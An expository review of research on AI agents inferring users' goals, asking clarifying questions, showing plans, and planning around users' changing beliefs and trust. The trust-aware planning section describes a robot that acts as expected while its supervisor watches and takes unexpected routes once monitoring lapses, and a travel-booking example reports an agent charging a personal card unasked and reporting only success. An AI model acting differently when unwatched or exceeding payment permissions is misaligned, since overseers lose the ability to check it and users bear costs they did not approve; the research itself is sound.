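Sikes and Sreedharan adapted goal alignment to language models in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, using 500 problems from five planning domains. They gave each language model the user's and the agent's models of the task, the user's plan, and some of the user's goals, and asked it to name all the goals. The language models were fairly small and had freely downloadable weights. None of them asked a question unprompted, which isn't surprising because the prompts told them to give a final answer straight away.

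In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, which another language model that knew the goals answered for the user. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right goals with and without the answers, using the same wording.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
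| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions clearly helped in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, but Qwen did worse in the other four domains. One reason is that it added goals the user didn't have in more than a third of its answers after asking questions, up from about 11% without them. The simulated user also imitated a person poorly. It often listed all the goals, which should have made the task easy, and at other times gave false information. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge both problems. Their results suggest that a model can fail to use an answer even when it contains the information the model needs.

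Larger models ask questions when they have a tool for it, but not consistently. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in three existing tests of agents and let the agents consult a simulated user. On tasks that required many software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On code repair, the figures were 81% and 0%. Asking often helped. Claude Opus 4.5 could do all the tool-use tasks with full instructions. With details missing, it succeeded on 47% of them when it could not ask and 78% when it could, counting a task as a success if any of three attempts worked.

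These rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the set-up. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of its attempts at simulated office work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) drew its tasks from the same collection but found that the same model asked in 23% of sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts in the first study and 52% of sessions in the second.

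Gulati and colleagues mainly studied timing, supplying the missing information at fixed points in a task whether or not the agent had asked for it. On the tool-use tasks, agents that didn't know what they were meant to produce had a success rate of 0.40. Telling them a tenth of the way through raised it to 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions from the start (0.80). Telling them at 30% raised it only to 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which file or data source to use stayed more useful up to the halfway point, but agents given it at 90% did worse than agents never given it (0.25 compared with 0.33). Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, but it makes sense that agents need to know the goal early, since nearly everything they do depends on it. When the models chose when to ask, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on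 average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway. That is too late for a question about the goal, especially if the agent has already done something hard to undo, such as deleting a folder.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. It removed or made vague the goal, the context or the constraints, such as which files the agent was allowed to open. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task within its constraints 76.5% of the time. Without a stated goal, this fell to 12.5%. Without stated constraints, the agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a constraint every time.

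Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information. Even so, success rose only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, while it rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing. The agents seldom asked about constraints. An agent that doesn't know what to produce will probably get stuck and notice, but one that doesn't know about a rule can finish without any sign of trouble. The office worker's first request lacked a constraint in this way, since it gave a clear goal but didn't rule out deletion.

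It would be unfair to expect an agent to guess every unstated rule, and some in the study may have been impossible to foresee. But the planning methods have an advantage because they compare what the agent can do with what the user thinks it can do. They therefore flag deletion as something to ask about even when the task is going smoothly. A language model would need some estimate of the user's beliefs to do the same.

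The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage an agent's tools and the information it sees. Averaged over the incomplete instructions, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Developers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

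### What asking costs the user

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied bug reports with missing details and found that an agent's success often levelled off or fell as it asked more questions. The agent sometimes asked for things that a person reporting a bug is unlikely to know, such as a program's internal state. Questions about visible behaviour, such as the text of an error message, were easier to answer. The researchers trained a small model to ask for information that was both useful and likely to be available. With this model's questions, a coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs, about the same as with GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The simulated user had the complete bug report, so information counted as available if it was in the report. A real person might know less, or might remember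 something the report left out.

An agent can also ask fewer questions when it knows the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher with the waiting user than when it couldn't ask questions, and 16.7 points higher with the busy one. It therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the study didn't measure.

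Questions can also make people check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. In the smart-lock task, the brief required installation within a week, and the assistant might ask whether participants wanted to install the lock themselves.

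People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no different. Within this group, people were more likely to accept a recommendation that broke a requirement if the requirement concerned a part of the decision that a question had covered.

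That last result may have occurred because answering a question reassured people about that part of the decision, or because they liked that the recommendation followed the preference they had just given. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because the questions also made the recommendations more personal. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants' pay didn't depend on finding mistakes. But they could check the brief, and a recommendation that follows a preference can still break a requirement.

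Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding helps explain why this happens. When an agent asks a sensible question, that is evidence that it has understood the user, who may then stop checking. Suppose the office worker's agent asks whether to arrange the archive by client or by year. She chooses by client, and the agent does this but also archives the lease she had told it to leave on the drive. The client folders show that it understood her answer, but not that it followed the rest of her request.

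## Showing plans and learned objectives so that users can correct them

A question shows the user only the part of the agent's interpretation that the agent had already identified as uncertain. When the office worker chose between clients and years, she couldn't tell from the question that the agent was about to move the lease. If the agent had listed the folders it meant to archive, she could have spotted the lease. Seeing the agent's interpretation lets a user find mistakes that the agent had no reason to ask about. Unlike minimal explanations and well-chosen questions, this approach doesn't require the agent to estimate the user's beliefs, but the user has to do the checking.

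The agent could show her its *plan*, such as a list of the forty folders it will archive tonight, which is concrete but covers only one job. It could show *examples of its behaviour*, such as what it would do with five sample folders. These are quick to judge, but she would have to guess the rule behind them. The agent could also state its *estimate of the objective*, perhaps that free space matters more to her than having old projects to hand. This would carry over to the next job, but she would have to work out what the agent would do as a result. It could also tell her its *limits*. If she learns that it can see when someone last edited a file but not whether a project is finished, she will know which folders to check.

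### Scouts that explain their proposals

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of robots learning a user's values while the user learned what the robots took those values to be. In its game, a human commander works with three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The commander is given percentages for the importance of each goal. The scouts don't see these and start with an estimate of 25% for each. In every round, each scout proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. The scouts then revise their estimates and move without proposing again, so the commander can't keep rejecting routes until they propose one she likes.

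The scouts first take her answers at face value. If $\theta$ is their current estimate of the four percentages, they assume that she accepts proposal $i$ with probability

$$P(\text{accept } i)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top f_i)}{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top f_i)+\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top f_{\neg i})}.$$

$f_i$ measures what plans that include the proposal would achieve on each goal, and $f_{\neg i}$ does the same for plans that leave it out. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent answers. RLHF uses this formula to compare two segments, and the scouts adjust $\theta$ to make her actual answers more probable.

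They also assume that she is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight possible replies, and the scouts expect her to favour replies that would bring their estimate close to the true values $\theta^*$:

$$Q(m)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-\beta'\,\lVert\theta+\eta\,g(m)-\theta^*\rVert^2\big).$$

The term $g(m)$ is the direction in which reply $m$ would move the estimate if taken at face value, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta'$ measures how reliably she picks the most helpful reply. A commander who cares mainly about the devices might reject a decent quick route, because accepting it would teach the scouts to value speed.

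She can teach in this way only if she knows the scouts' current estimate, $\theta$. The scouts therefore propose the routes that are best by that estimate, even when they would learn more about her from other proposals. If they ignore the devices in all three routes, she can infer that the scouts undervalue them.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether explanations also helped, using 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. Another also read a short reason, such as that a route was in the top 1% for saving time. The third read the reason, each route's drawbacks, and how the scouts' estimate was changing.

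The researchers scored each estimate by how well it ranked the goals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The scouts' estimates of the commander's values scored about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, this means the scouts correctly ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the six pairs that four goals make. Their estimates settled within the first quarter of the game. The commanders regularly used sliders to report what they thought the scouts believed. Their estimates settled later, halfway through the game with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with short ones. Without explanations, the commanders' estimates did not improve, even though the proposals were meant to reveal what the scouts believed.

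Commanders who received full explanations understood the scouts more accurately than those who received short ones, but the scouts learned about equally well in both groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game left commanders little attention for the details, or that eight possible replies were too few for a better understanding to improve their teaching. Trust didn't differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The researchers left it to later work to test whether better estimates led to better missions. The commanders were also teaching values they had just been given, whereas the values of a person still working out what she wants would change while the scouts were learning them.

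Later, robotics researchers tried telling the user only which part of the objective was missing. Developers of language-model agents have used plain-text plans and rules that users can edit.

### Naming the feature that a robot has misunderstood

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table by guiding it through the movement several times. She keeps the cup upright every time, but the arm passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

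$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. The two appear only as a product, so indifference and inattention produce the same demonstrations.

To find the neglected feature, the robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in two simulated sets, one in which the demonstrator attends to the feature and one in which she ignores it. If the observed variation is four times as likely when she ignores the laptop, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected it is 80%. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the user,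 "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from these, the robot gives the laptop a high weight and the other features a low one, and it does the reverse when learning from the original demonstrations.

In simulations, this method recovered the objective better than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, after showing the movement based on its current estimate of the objective, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose that feature in advance, so the study tested only the robot's message and not its method of choosing features.

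The message hardly changed the average demonstration. In the task about keeping away from a person, the average distance score was 0.412 when the robot made no comment, 0.393 when it showed its own movement and 0.418 when it named the feature. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the message in two ways. Some thought the robot needed to see a safe working distance, and moved closer to the person than before. Others thought it should stay as far away as possible. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, but the variation between participants rose to 0.099, from 0.022 with no comment and 0.031 after the robot's own movement. The change was probably also small because the researchers had told everyone about all four objectives and repeated them before each condition. Someone who had forgotten about the laptop might have gained more from the reminder.

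The robot's learned objective improved slightly when it named the feature (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1) and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. But this comparison used the special weights only for the demonstrations that followed the message. Without the weights, those demonstrations also made the learned objective slightly worse, and when all three conditions used them, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from the robot knowing what the person was attending to. The message still contributes, because it gives the robot a reason to assume the person was attending to the named feature.

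Five participants preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot move, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching said it gave them a specific movement to correct, but people who watched often misidentified what the robot had misunderstood. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. They also suggest that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, since a request to focus on the laptop implies that the laptop matters.

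### Stating assumptions, permissions and memory

Language-model agents can state their interpretation of a request in ordinary sentences. In Long and Chilton's travel-booking example, a user at Columbia University in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work, and explains that LaGuardia is closer than the other New York airports. Each detail is a guess that she can correct, as she does with her $100 rule about JFK. She might not have thought of that rule if the agent had simply asked for her criteria.

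In another version, the agent finds a suitable flight but discovers that the company's payment account has expired. It uses a personal card saved on the booking page and reports only that the flight is booked. Long and Chilton argue that the agent treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. Showing the user the plan beforehand would not have helped, because the agent learned about the expired account only while booking. It needed either a rule against changing who pays or the judgement to stop and ask.

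They also suggest that an agent report how its results compare with the user's requirements. For example, if a flight lands half an hour after the user's deadline, the agent would say so instead of only reporting "Your flight is confirmed."

An agent can also correct a user's expectations about what it will remember. If it says that her airport preference applies only to this booking, she knows to repeat it next time. But when an agent does remember, a user who lets it charge her personal card once may find that it keeps doing so, and that she has to claim the money back after every trip. Long and Chilton propose that the agent point out when the company account is working again and ask whether to switch back.

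The paper proposes these designs but doesn't test them. The idea of setting expectations in advance predates today's agents. Long and Chilton cite Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett's *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), which explored designs for adjusting what users expect of an AI system. The kind of notice probably matters a lot. Announcing the AI's accuracy did little in the face-judging experiment, but a notice about a specific booking or payment card at least lets the user see what she may need to do differently.

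### Turning corrections into rules

Long and Chilton also helped to build an agent that works in this way, described in *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It organises a university seminar by emailing speakers and fitting them into dates. It follows plain-language rules, such as when to send a reminder, and highlights the rule behind each plan it proposes. The organiser approves the plan, then the individual actions, then the emails. When a speaker asks to appear by Zoom and no rule covers this, the system stops and asks the organiser, whose answer becomes a new rule. The organiser can also rehearse with simulated speakers to see how the system behaves before it emails real ones.

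Ten people used the system in simulation on two consecutive days. On seven-point scales, their average comfort with letting AI draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and with letting it send them from about 3 to 4.3. Their reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75. Their reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, just short of statistical significance. They became no more comfortable with letting the system send emails asking a speaker to clarify something, which depend on noticing what is unclear.

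The study had no comparison group, so the drop in effort could come from doing a similar task twice. It also didn't check whether participants were right to become more comfortable. One said that she now only skimmed other parts of the system because it flagged whatever it didn't know. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the system correctly judged whether a situation needed flagging 93% of the time. If any of the other 7% were problems it failed to flag, a user who checks only flagged items will miss them.

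The Zoom rule also turns one decision into a general permission. The organiser may have wanted to make an exception only for a professor he was keen to have. At least the rule is visible and he can edit it. Two organisers used the system for three real events lasting 4 to 12 days. They still approved every action and had to keep adjusting the system's rules and tone. One said she needed to go back to simulation because "real life is super complex".

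### Whether approving a plan improves the result

Many users already want to see an agent's plan before it acts. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. One of the 15 behaviours it identified was presenting a plan for approval before carrying it out.

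*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a controlled experiment with less encouraging results, had 248 people carry out six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started and others couldn't. Within each group, some could check and correct each action and others had to accept whatever the agent did. The agent ran on the old GPT-3.5 model. The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The trust percentages are calculated from the study's published scores.

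| Task | Plan quality (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and since the agent could take only one action per step, it always missed one. The researchers conclude that plausible plans mislead people, and the currency task supports this. But they count trust as mistaken whenever a plan scores below 5, although they had asked people whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome. By that measure, most people were wrong to trust the credit-card plan, which worked 78% of the time, and right to trust the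 trip plan, which worked 6% of the time. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements.

Editing plans did little good overall. It raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited correct plans, and success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when users could edit only the plan. Average plan quality fell slightly, and people who could edit plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. As agents get better at planning, more of these edits will change plans that were already right.

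Letting users check each action helped most on the trip task, raising success from 3–6% to 22–23%, because they could reject the wrong itinerary. Averaged over all tasks, people who could change both the plan and the actions got the most correct results (56%, compared with 54% for full automation), but the difference wasn't significant. Neither form of involvement changed people's general trust in the agent.

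He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, gave 13 people plans drawn as diagrams of connected steps, with errors planted in them. Ten preferred to inspect and repair a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Extra editing tools, such as one for having a language model rewrite only selected steps, somewhat reduced the conversation needed but didn't lead to better plans.

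A separate test suggests why such local rewrites may work poorly. On mathematical problems, plans gave the right answer 84% of the time after the language model rewrote the whole plan, but 55% of the time after it rewrote only the selected steps. For the partial rewrites, the model was given only those steps and their connections to the rest of the plan. Correcting only the part that looks wrong leaves the rest unchanged, but the new part may not fit with it.

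### Long plans, habitual approval and later departures

It is hard to choose the right amount of detail for a plan. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* called the plans "far, far too detailed", and another mostly left them unchanged because they looked fine. Plans can also be too vague. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports that teams of agents often produce plans at the wrong level of detail, so the agent that carries out a step has to interpret it. Users responded by adding more specific instructions. For example, the step "Archive old projects" is quick to read, but it doesn't show that the user and the agent disagree about what "old" means. Listing all four hundred folders to be archived would make this clear, but users may not read the list.

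People also stop reading what they are shown. In the study with planted errors, where sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, participants came to trust the language model's editing tools more as they used them, but as they tired they began to accept plausible results without checking. Anthropic's paid testers similarly caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. In a lab study of *Cocoa* (2024), a system for planning jointly with an agent, users accepted most of the proposed steps unchanged, but acceptance alone doesn't show whether the steps were good or users didn't look closely.

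A user who has read a plan carefully can still be misled if the agent later departs from it. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst whose agent is copying figures into a long online form. An unexpected window appears, and the agent works around it without showing what changed. Later it enters a number in the wrong field. When the analyst objects, the agent redoes much of the plan instead of fixing that one step.

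One system keeps its plan on screen and shows any new steps before continuing, while leaving finished work alone. The user can edit a step, describe the correction or mark the right place on a screenshot. Without human help, the system did not fully succeed on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When experts guided it through those 26, intervening about twice per task, it did better on 23 and fully succeeded on 17 of them. Some might have gone better on a second attempt without help. The experts also knew what to look for, whereas the six people who tried an early version struggled to understand the proposed plans and the changes to them.

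A departure from the plan can also be easier for the user to check than the original plan. Suppose the office worker approves a plan to archive forty folders, and the archive fills up after thirty. If the agent deletes the other ten, it has still followed most of the plan she approved. If it instead stops, shows her those ten folders and explains why, she has only ten folders to check rather than forty, and she knows what the problem is.

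## Planning over repeated interaction when beliefs and requests both change

When the agent stops and shows the office worker ten folders, it also changes what she will expect next time. She may assume that it always stops when something goes wrong, and leave instructions for that case out of her next request. An agent that considers only tonight's job will miss this effect. To plan for it, the agent needs a model in which its actions can change both her beliefs and her requests.

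### A model with three changing parts

Published models each cover part of this loop, but one general form can hold them all. At step $t$, the state is

$$s_t=(e_t,\;m_t,\;g_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the state of the task, such as which files are where, $m_t$ is the user's model of the agent, and $g_t$ is her current specification. What she ultimately wants, $\theta$, stays fixed for now. Each part of the state has its own update rule:

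$$e_{t+1}\sim T(e_t,a_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=U(m_t,y_t),\qquad g_{t+1}\sim G(\theta,m_{t+1},y_t).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the new value is partly random. The agent's action $a_t$ changes the files. The user sees part of the result, $y_t$, which may be nothing if she isn't watching, and revises her beliefs. She then decides what to ask for, given what she wants, what she has seen and what she expects the agent to do anyway.

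The agent can see the files and read the request, but it can't see $m_t$ or $\theta$. Its problem is therefore a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and wishes the user might have, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever she speaks, interrupts or stays silent. A good plan considers both the work an action gets done and what the agent and the user will each learn from it.

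Recent work on language models uses POMDPs to represent changing requests but leaves out what the user believes about the agent. Tack and colleagues treat the user's intent as the hidden part of the state and let it change from turn to turn. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed hidden task with an intent that becomes more specific during the conversation. Its simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. After the conversation, the assistant must pick the right task from 15 candidates. With requests this vague, 14 language models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on programming, while people reached 48%. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

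This simulated shopper behaves the same way whatever she might think the assistant can do. A real shopper might leave out the child's age if she believed the assistant remembered her last order. The rule $G$ allows requests to depend on beliefs in this way, so a modest change in belief can reverse the meaning of a request.

### When silence is informative

The shared drive can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the agent will delete old files unless someone objects. Losing files she wants would cost a user 100, and telling the agent to keep them takes an effort worth 8. If $q$ is her belief that the agent will archive the files anyway, she speaks only if

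$$(1-q)\cdot 100>8,$$

which means only if $q$ is below 0.92. At $q=0.95$ she expects to lose 5 by saying nothing, so she stays silent. At $q=0.6$ she expects to lose 40, so she speaks. A user who doesn't need the files stays silent in both cases.

Suppose that 30% of users want the files kept, and the agent receives a request that doesn't mention them. If users believe $q=0.95$, none of them would have mentioned the files, so the chance that this user wants them kept is still 30%. If users believe $q=0.6$, anyone who wanted the files kept would have said so, and the agent can safely delete them.

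The agent could also show the user what it is about to delete. Suppose the preview adds a loss of 3, and correcting the plan adds a loss of 8 if the user wants the files. When the user's silence is uninformative, deleting without a preview has an expected loss of $0.3\times 100=30$, and previewing first has an expected loss of $3+0.3\times 8=5.4$. The table adds two more complicated cases.

| What the agent knows about the silent user | Chance she wants the files | Average cost of silent deletion | Average cost of a preview |
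|---|---|---|---|
| She believes $q=0.95$ | 30% | 30 | 5.4 |
| She believes $q=0.6$ | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Either belief is equally likely | 17.6% | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| She believes $q=0.6$ but forgets to speak one time in ten | 4.1% | 4.1 | 3.3 |

A preview is worthwhile whenever the chance that she wants the files is above about 3.3%, so even a little forgetfulness justifies one. The agent could archive everything instead, but storage may carry a penalty. If that penalty is $c$ per job, the penalty for a preview under uninformative silence is $5.4+0.3c$, which is lower than the penalty for archiving when $c$ is above about 7.7.

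Over repeated jobs, a preview can also teach the user what the agent does by default. Suppose she faces ten such jobs, each with different files and an independent 30% chance that she wants them kept. If one preview convinces her that the agent deletes by default, she will speak up whenever she wants files kept, and the agent needs no more previews. The ten jobs then cost $3+10\times 2.4=27$ on average, compared with 54 if the agent previews every job. With silent deletion, she can learn the default only by losing files she wanted. If she notices the first loss and speaks up from then on, the average cost is about 113, and if she never notices, it is 300.

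The agent also has to update its estimate of her beliefs. Suppose she starts at $q=0.6$, asks it to keep the files, and sees it comply. She assumes it will remember, so her $q$ rises to 0.95 and next time she says nothing. If the agent has stored neither her request nor the change in her belief, it will conclude from her silence that she doesn't mind, and delete the files.

*MILE* (2025), a method for learning from people who interrupt a robot, uses a softer version of the rule for speaking up. In its model, a person is more likely to intervene the more the value of her own action exceeds that of the action she expects from the robot. What the robot can infer when she doesn't intervene therefore depends on what she expects it to do. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that train a robot simply to avoid being interrupted. These methods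 rely on interruptions carrying enough information to determine the wanted behaviour, and one such method did worse as the signal became weaker.

Users' corrections are also imperfect evidence. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action had a higher estimated long-run value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. An agent can reasonably infer from a correction that the person was dissatisfied, but not that it should copy what they did next.

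### Active explicable planning

A user can revise her beliefs about an agent while watching it perform a task. Earlier work on explicable behaviour assumed the user had one fixed picture of the agent and compared plans with that picture. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) instead tracks a changing probability distribution over the pictures the user might have.

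In Hanni and Zhang's example, a robot has to fetch four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. Heat can damage it, so it avoids long corridors near the fire, but its supervisor doesn't know this. She expects it to take the shortest route, which collects the valuables in the order D, C, A, B. The robot's most efficient plan is C, D, A, B. Seeing it start with C, she may work out that it is avoiding the fire, but then it takes a short passage beside the fire to reach A, which is confusing. Their method chooses C, D, B, A. This is slightly less efficient because the robot goes round the passage, but by then the supervisor expects it to keep away from the fire.

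To find such a plan, the method scores each action against what the user would believe by the time she sees it:

$$\mathcal{E}_A(\pi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{M} b^t(M)\,P(\pi[t]\mid M).$$

$T$ is now the number of steps, $b^t(M)$ is the probability that she holds model $M$ at step $t$, and $P(\pi[t]\mid M)$ is the probability that someone with that model would expect the plan's next action. The method assumes that she considers lower-cost plans more likely. The robot picks the plan with the highest score after subtracting its weighted cost.

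After each action, the method updates the distribution:

$$b^t(M)\;\propto\;\sum_{M'}b^{t-1}(M')\sum_{\bar M}P(M\mid M',\bar M)\,P(\bar M)\,P(\pi[t]\mid \bar M).$$

$M'$ is the picture the user held before, and $\bar M$ is a temporary picture that would explain what she has just seen. The term $P(M\mid M',\bar M)$ describes how far she moves from the old picture towards the temporary one. If she had only seen the robot walk and now sees it fly, only temporary pictures in which it can fly would explain this, so her beliefs shift towards them.

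Hanni and Zhang tested the updates on block-stacking problems with 16 possible user models. When they carried the updates over ten problems, the probability of the true model rose steadily but slowly, because most actions fitted several models. On four problems, plans built for a fixed user model had a total cost of 32, while the new method's plans and the robot's ordinary optimal plans each had a total cost of 26. The new plans scored higher than the ordinary optimal plans on only one of the four problems, so this test gives little evidence of whether the method can find a useful compromise.

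A study with 60 people gives better evidence that beliefs change as a plan unfolds. Participants watched a taxi's schedule appear one passenger at a time. Distant passengers paid double, and participants had reason to expect light traffic because it was early morning, but traffic was heavy. The plan that fitted their initial belief served four distant passengers and lost money (a payoff of −2.4). The optimal plan earned 5.2, but it mixed near and distant passengers and left people divided about the traffic. The method's plan earned 4.2 by serving one distant passenger and then three nearby ones, after which most people concluded that traffic was heavy.

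The researchers asked all participants about the traffic after each step, which probably encouraged participants to think about it. Even so, the three schedules led people to different beliefs. The agent in this study could correct a false belief by choosing its actions well, but the plan that best matched the belief reinforced it.

Hanni and Zhang did not use a full POMDP because both the user's reactions and the plan's score depend on everything the robot has done so far, which makes an exact solution very hard to compute. Their method also assumes that the user watches every action and that the goal never changes. In terms of the general model, it has an update rule for beliefs but none for the specification.

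### Trust-aware planning

Users don't watch everything an agent does, and how much they watch depends partly on how earlier tasks went. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) have a robot act as its supervisor expects while she is still wary, then take more efficient but less expected routes once she checks less often.

For each task, the robot can choose among three kinds of plan. A *perfectly explicable* plan looks optimal to the supervisor, either because she already expected it or because the robot has explained it. An *optimal* plan takes the robot the least effort and comes without an explanation. A *balanced* plan gives up some explicability to reduce the robot's effort.

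The robot makes this choice with a second, upper-level MDP whose states are levels of trust. At level $i$, the supervisor monitors the robot with probability $\omega(i)$, which falls as trust rises. A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. For any other plan $\pi$, the chances are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{trust rises})&=1-\omega(i),\\
P(\text{trust stays the same})&=\omega(i)\,p(\pi),\\
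P(\text{trust falls})&=\omega(i)\,(1-p(\pi)),
\end{aligned}$$

where $p(\pi)$ is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects. Trust rises when she doesn't look, because she learns only that the robot reached its goal. At the top level it stays where it is instead.

The expected cost of a plan is

$$(1-\omega(i))\,C(\pi)+\omega(i)\,C_{\text{watched}}(\pi).$$

$C(\pi)$ is the full cost of carrying out the plan, including any explanation. If the supervisor is watching an unexpected plan, she stops it partway through, so $C_{\text{watched}}$ is the cost of the work done by then plus a penalty for not finishing.

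Suppose explaining costs the rescue robot too much, so its only explicable plan is the short route through the debris, at a cost of 12. The long route costs 8 if nobody stops the robot and, say, 20 if the commander does. Zahedi and colleagues later estimated monitoring rates of 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233 for four levels of trust. With those rates, and with trust falling whenever the commander sees the robot take the long route, the long-run cost per trip is about 14.6 if the robot always takes the long route, 12 if it always takes the short route, and about 11.0 if it takes the long route only when trust is at the top level.

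In a simulated Mars rover task, the best policy was to follow explicable plans at the three lowest levels of trust and the optimal plan at the highest. When trust started at the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for always following explicable plans.

Seventy-nine people, nearly all students, then supervised a robot for ten rounds. The robot's map differed from theirs. In each round, participants could either watch the robot and stop it if they chose, or earn 100 points by labelling images. They gained 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed, and gained 50 if they stopped it for doing something wrong. After every round, they answered four questions about trust, and their answers determined the robot's next task. The trust-aware robot followed explicable plans at the lower two trust levels and optimal plans at the upper two.

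| Robot's policy | Participants recruited | Average trust in the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 0.74 |
| Random choice of plan | 20 | 0.55 |
| Always optimal | 17 | 0.39 |

Another 18 people supervised an always-explicable robot. Their trust rose faster than the trust-aware group's, though the difference was not significant. The sum of the robot's effort and the minutes people spent monitoring averaged 156 in the trust-aware group and 3,170 in the always-explicable group.

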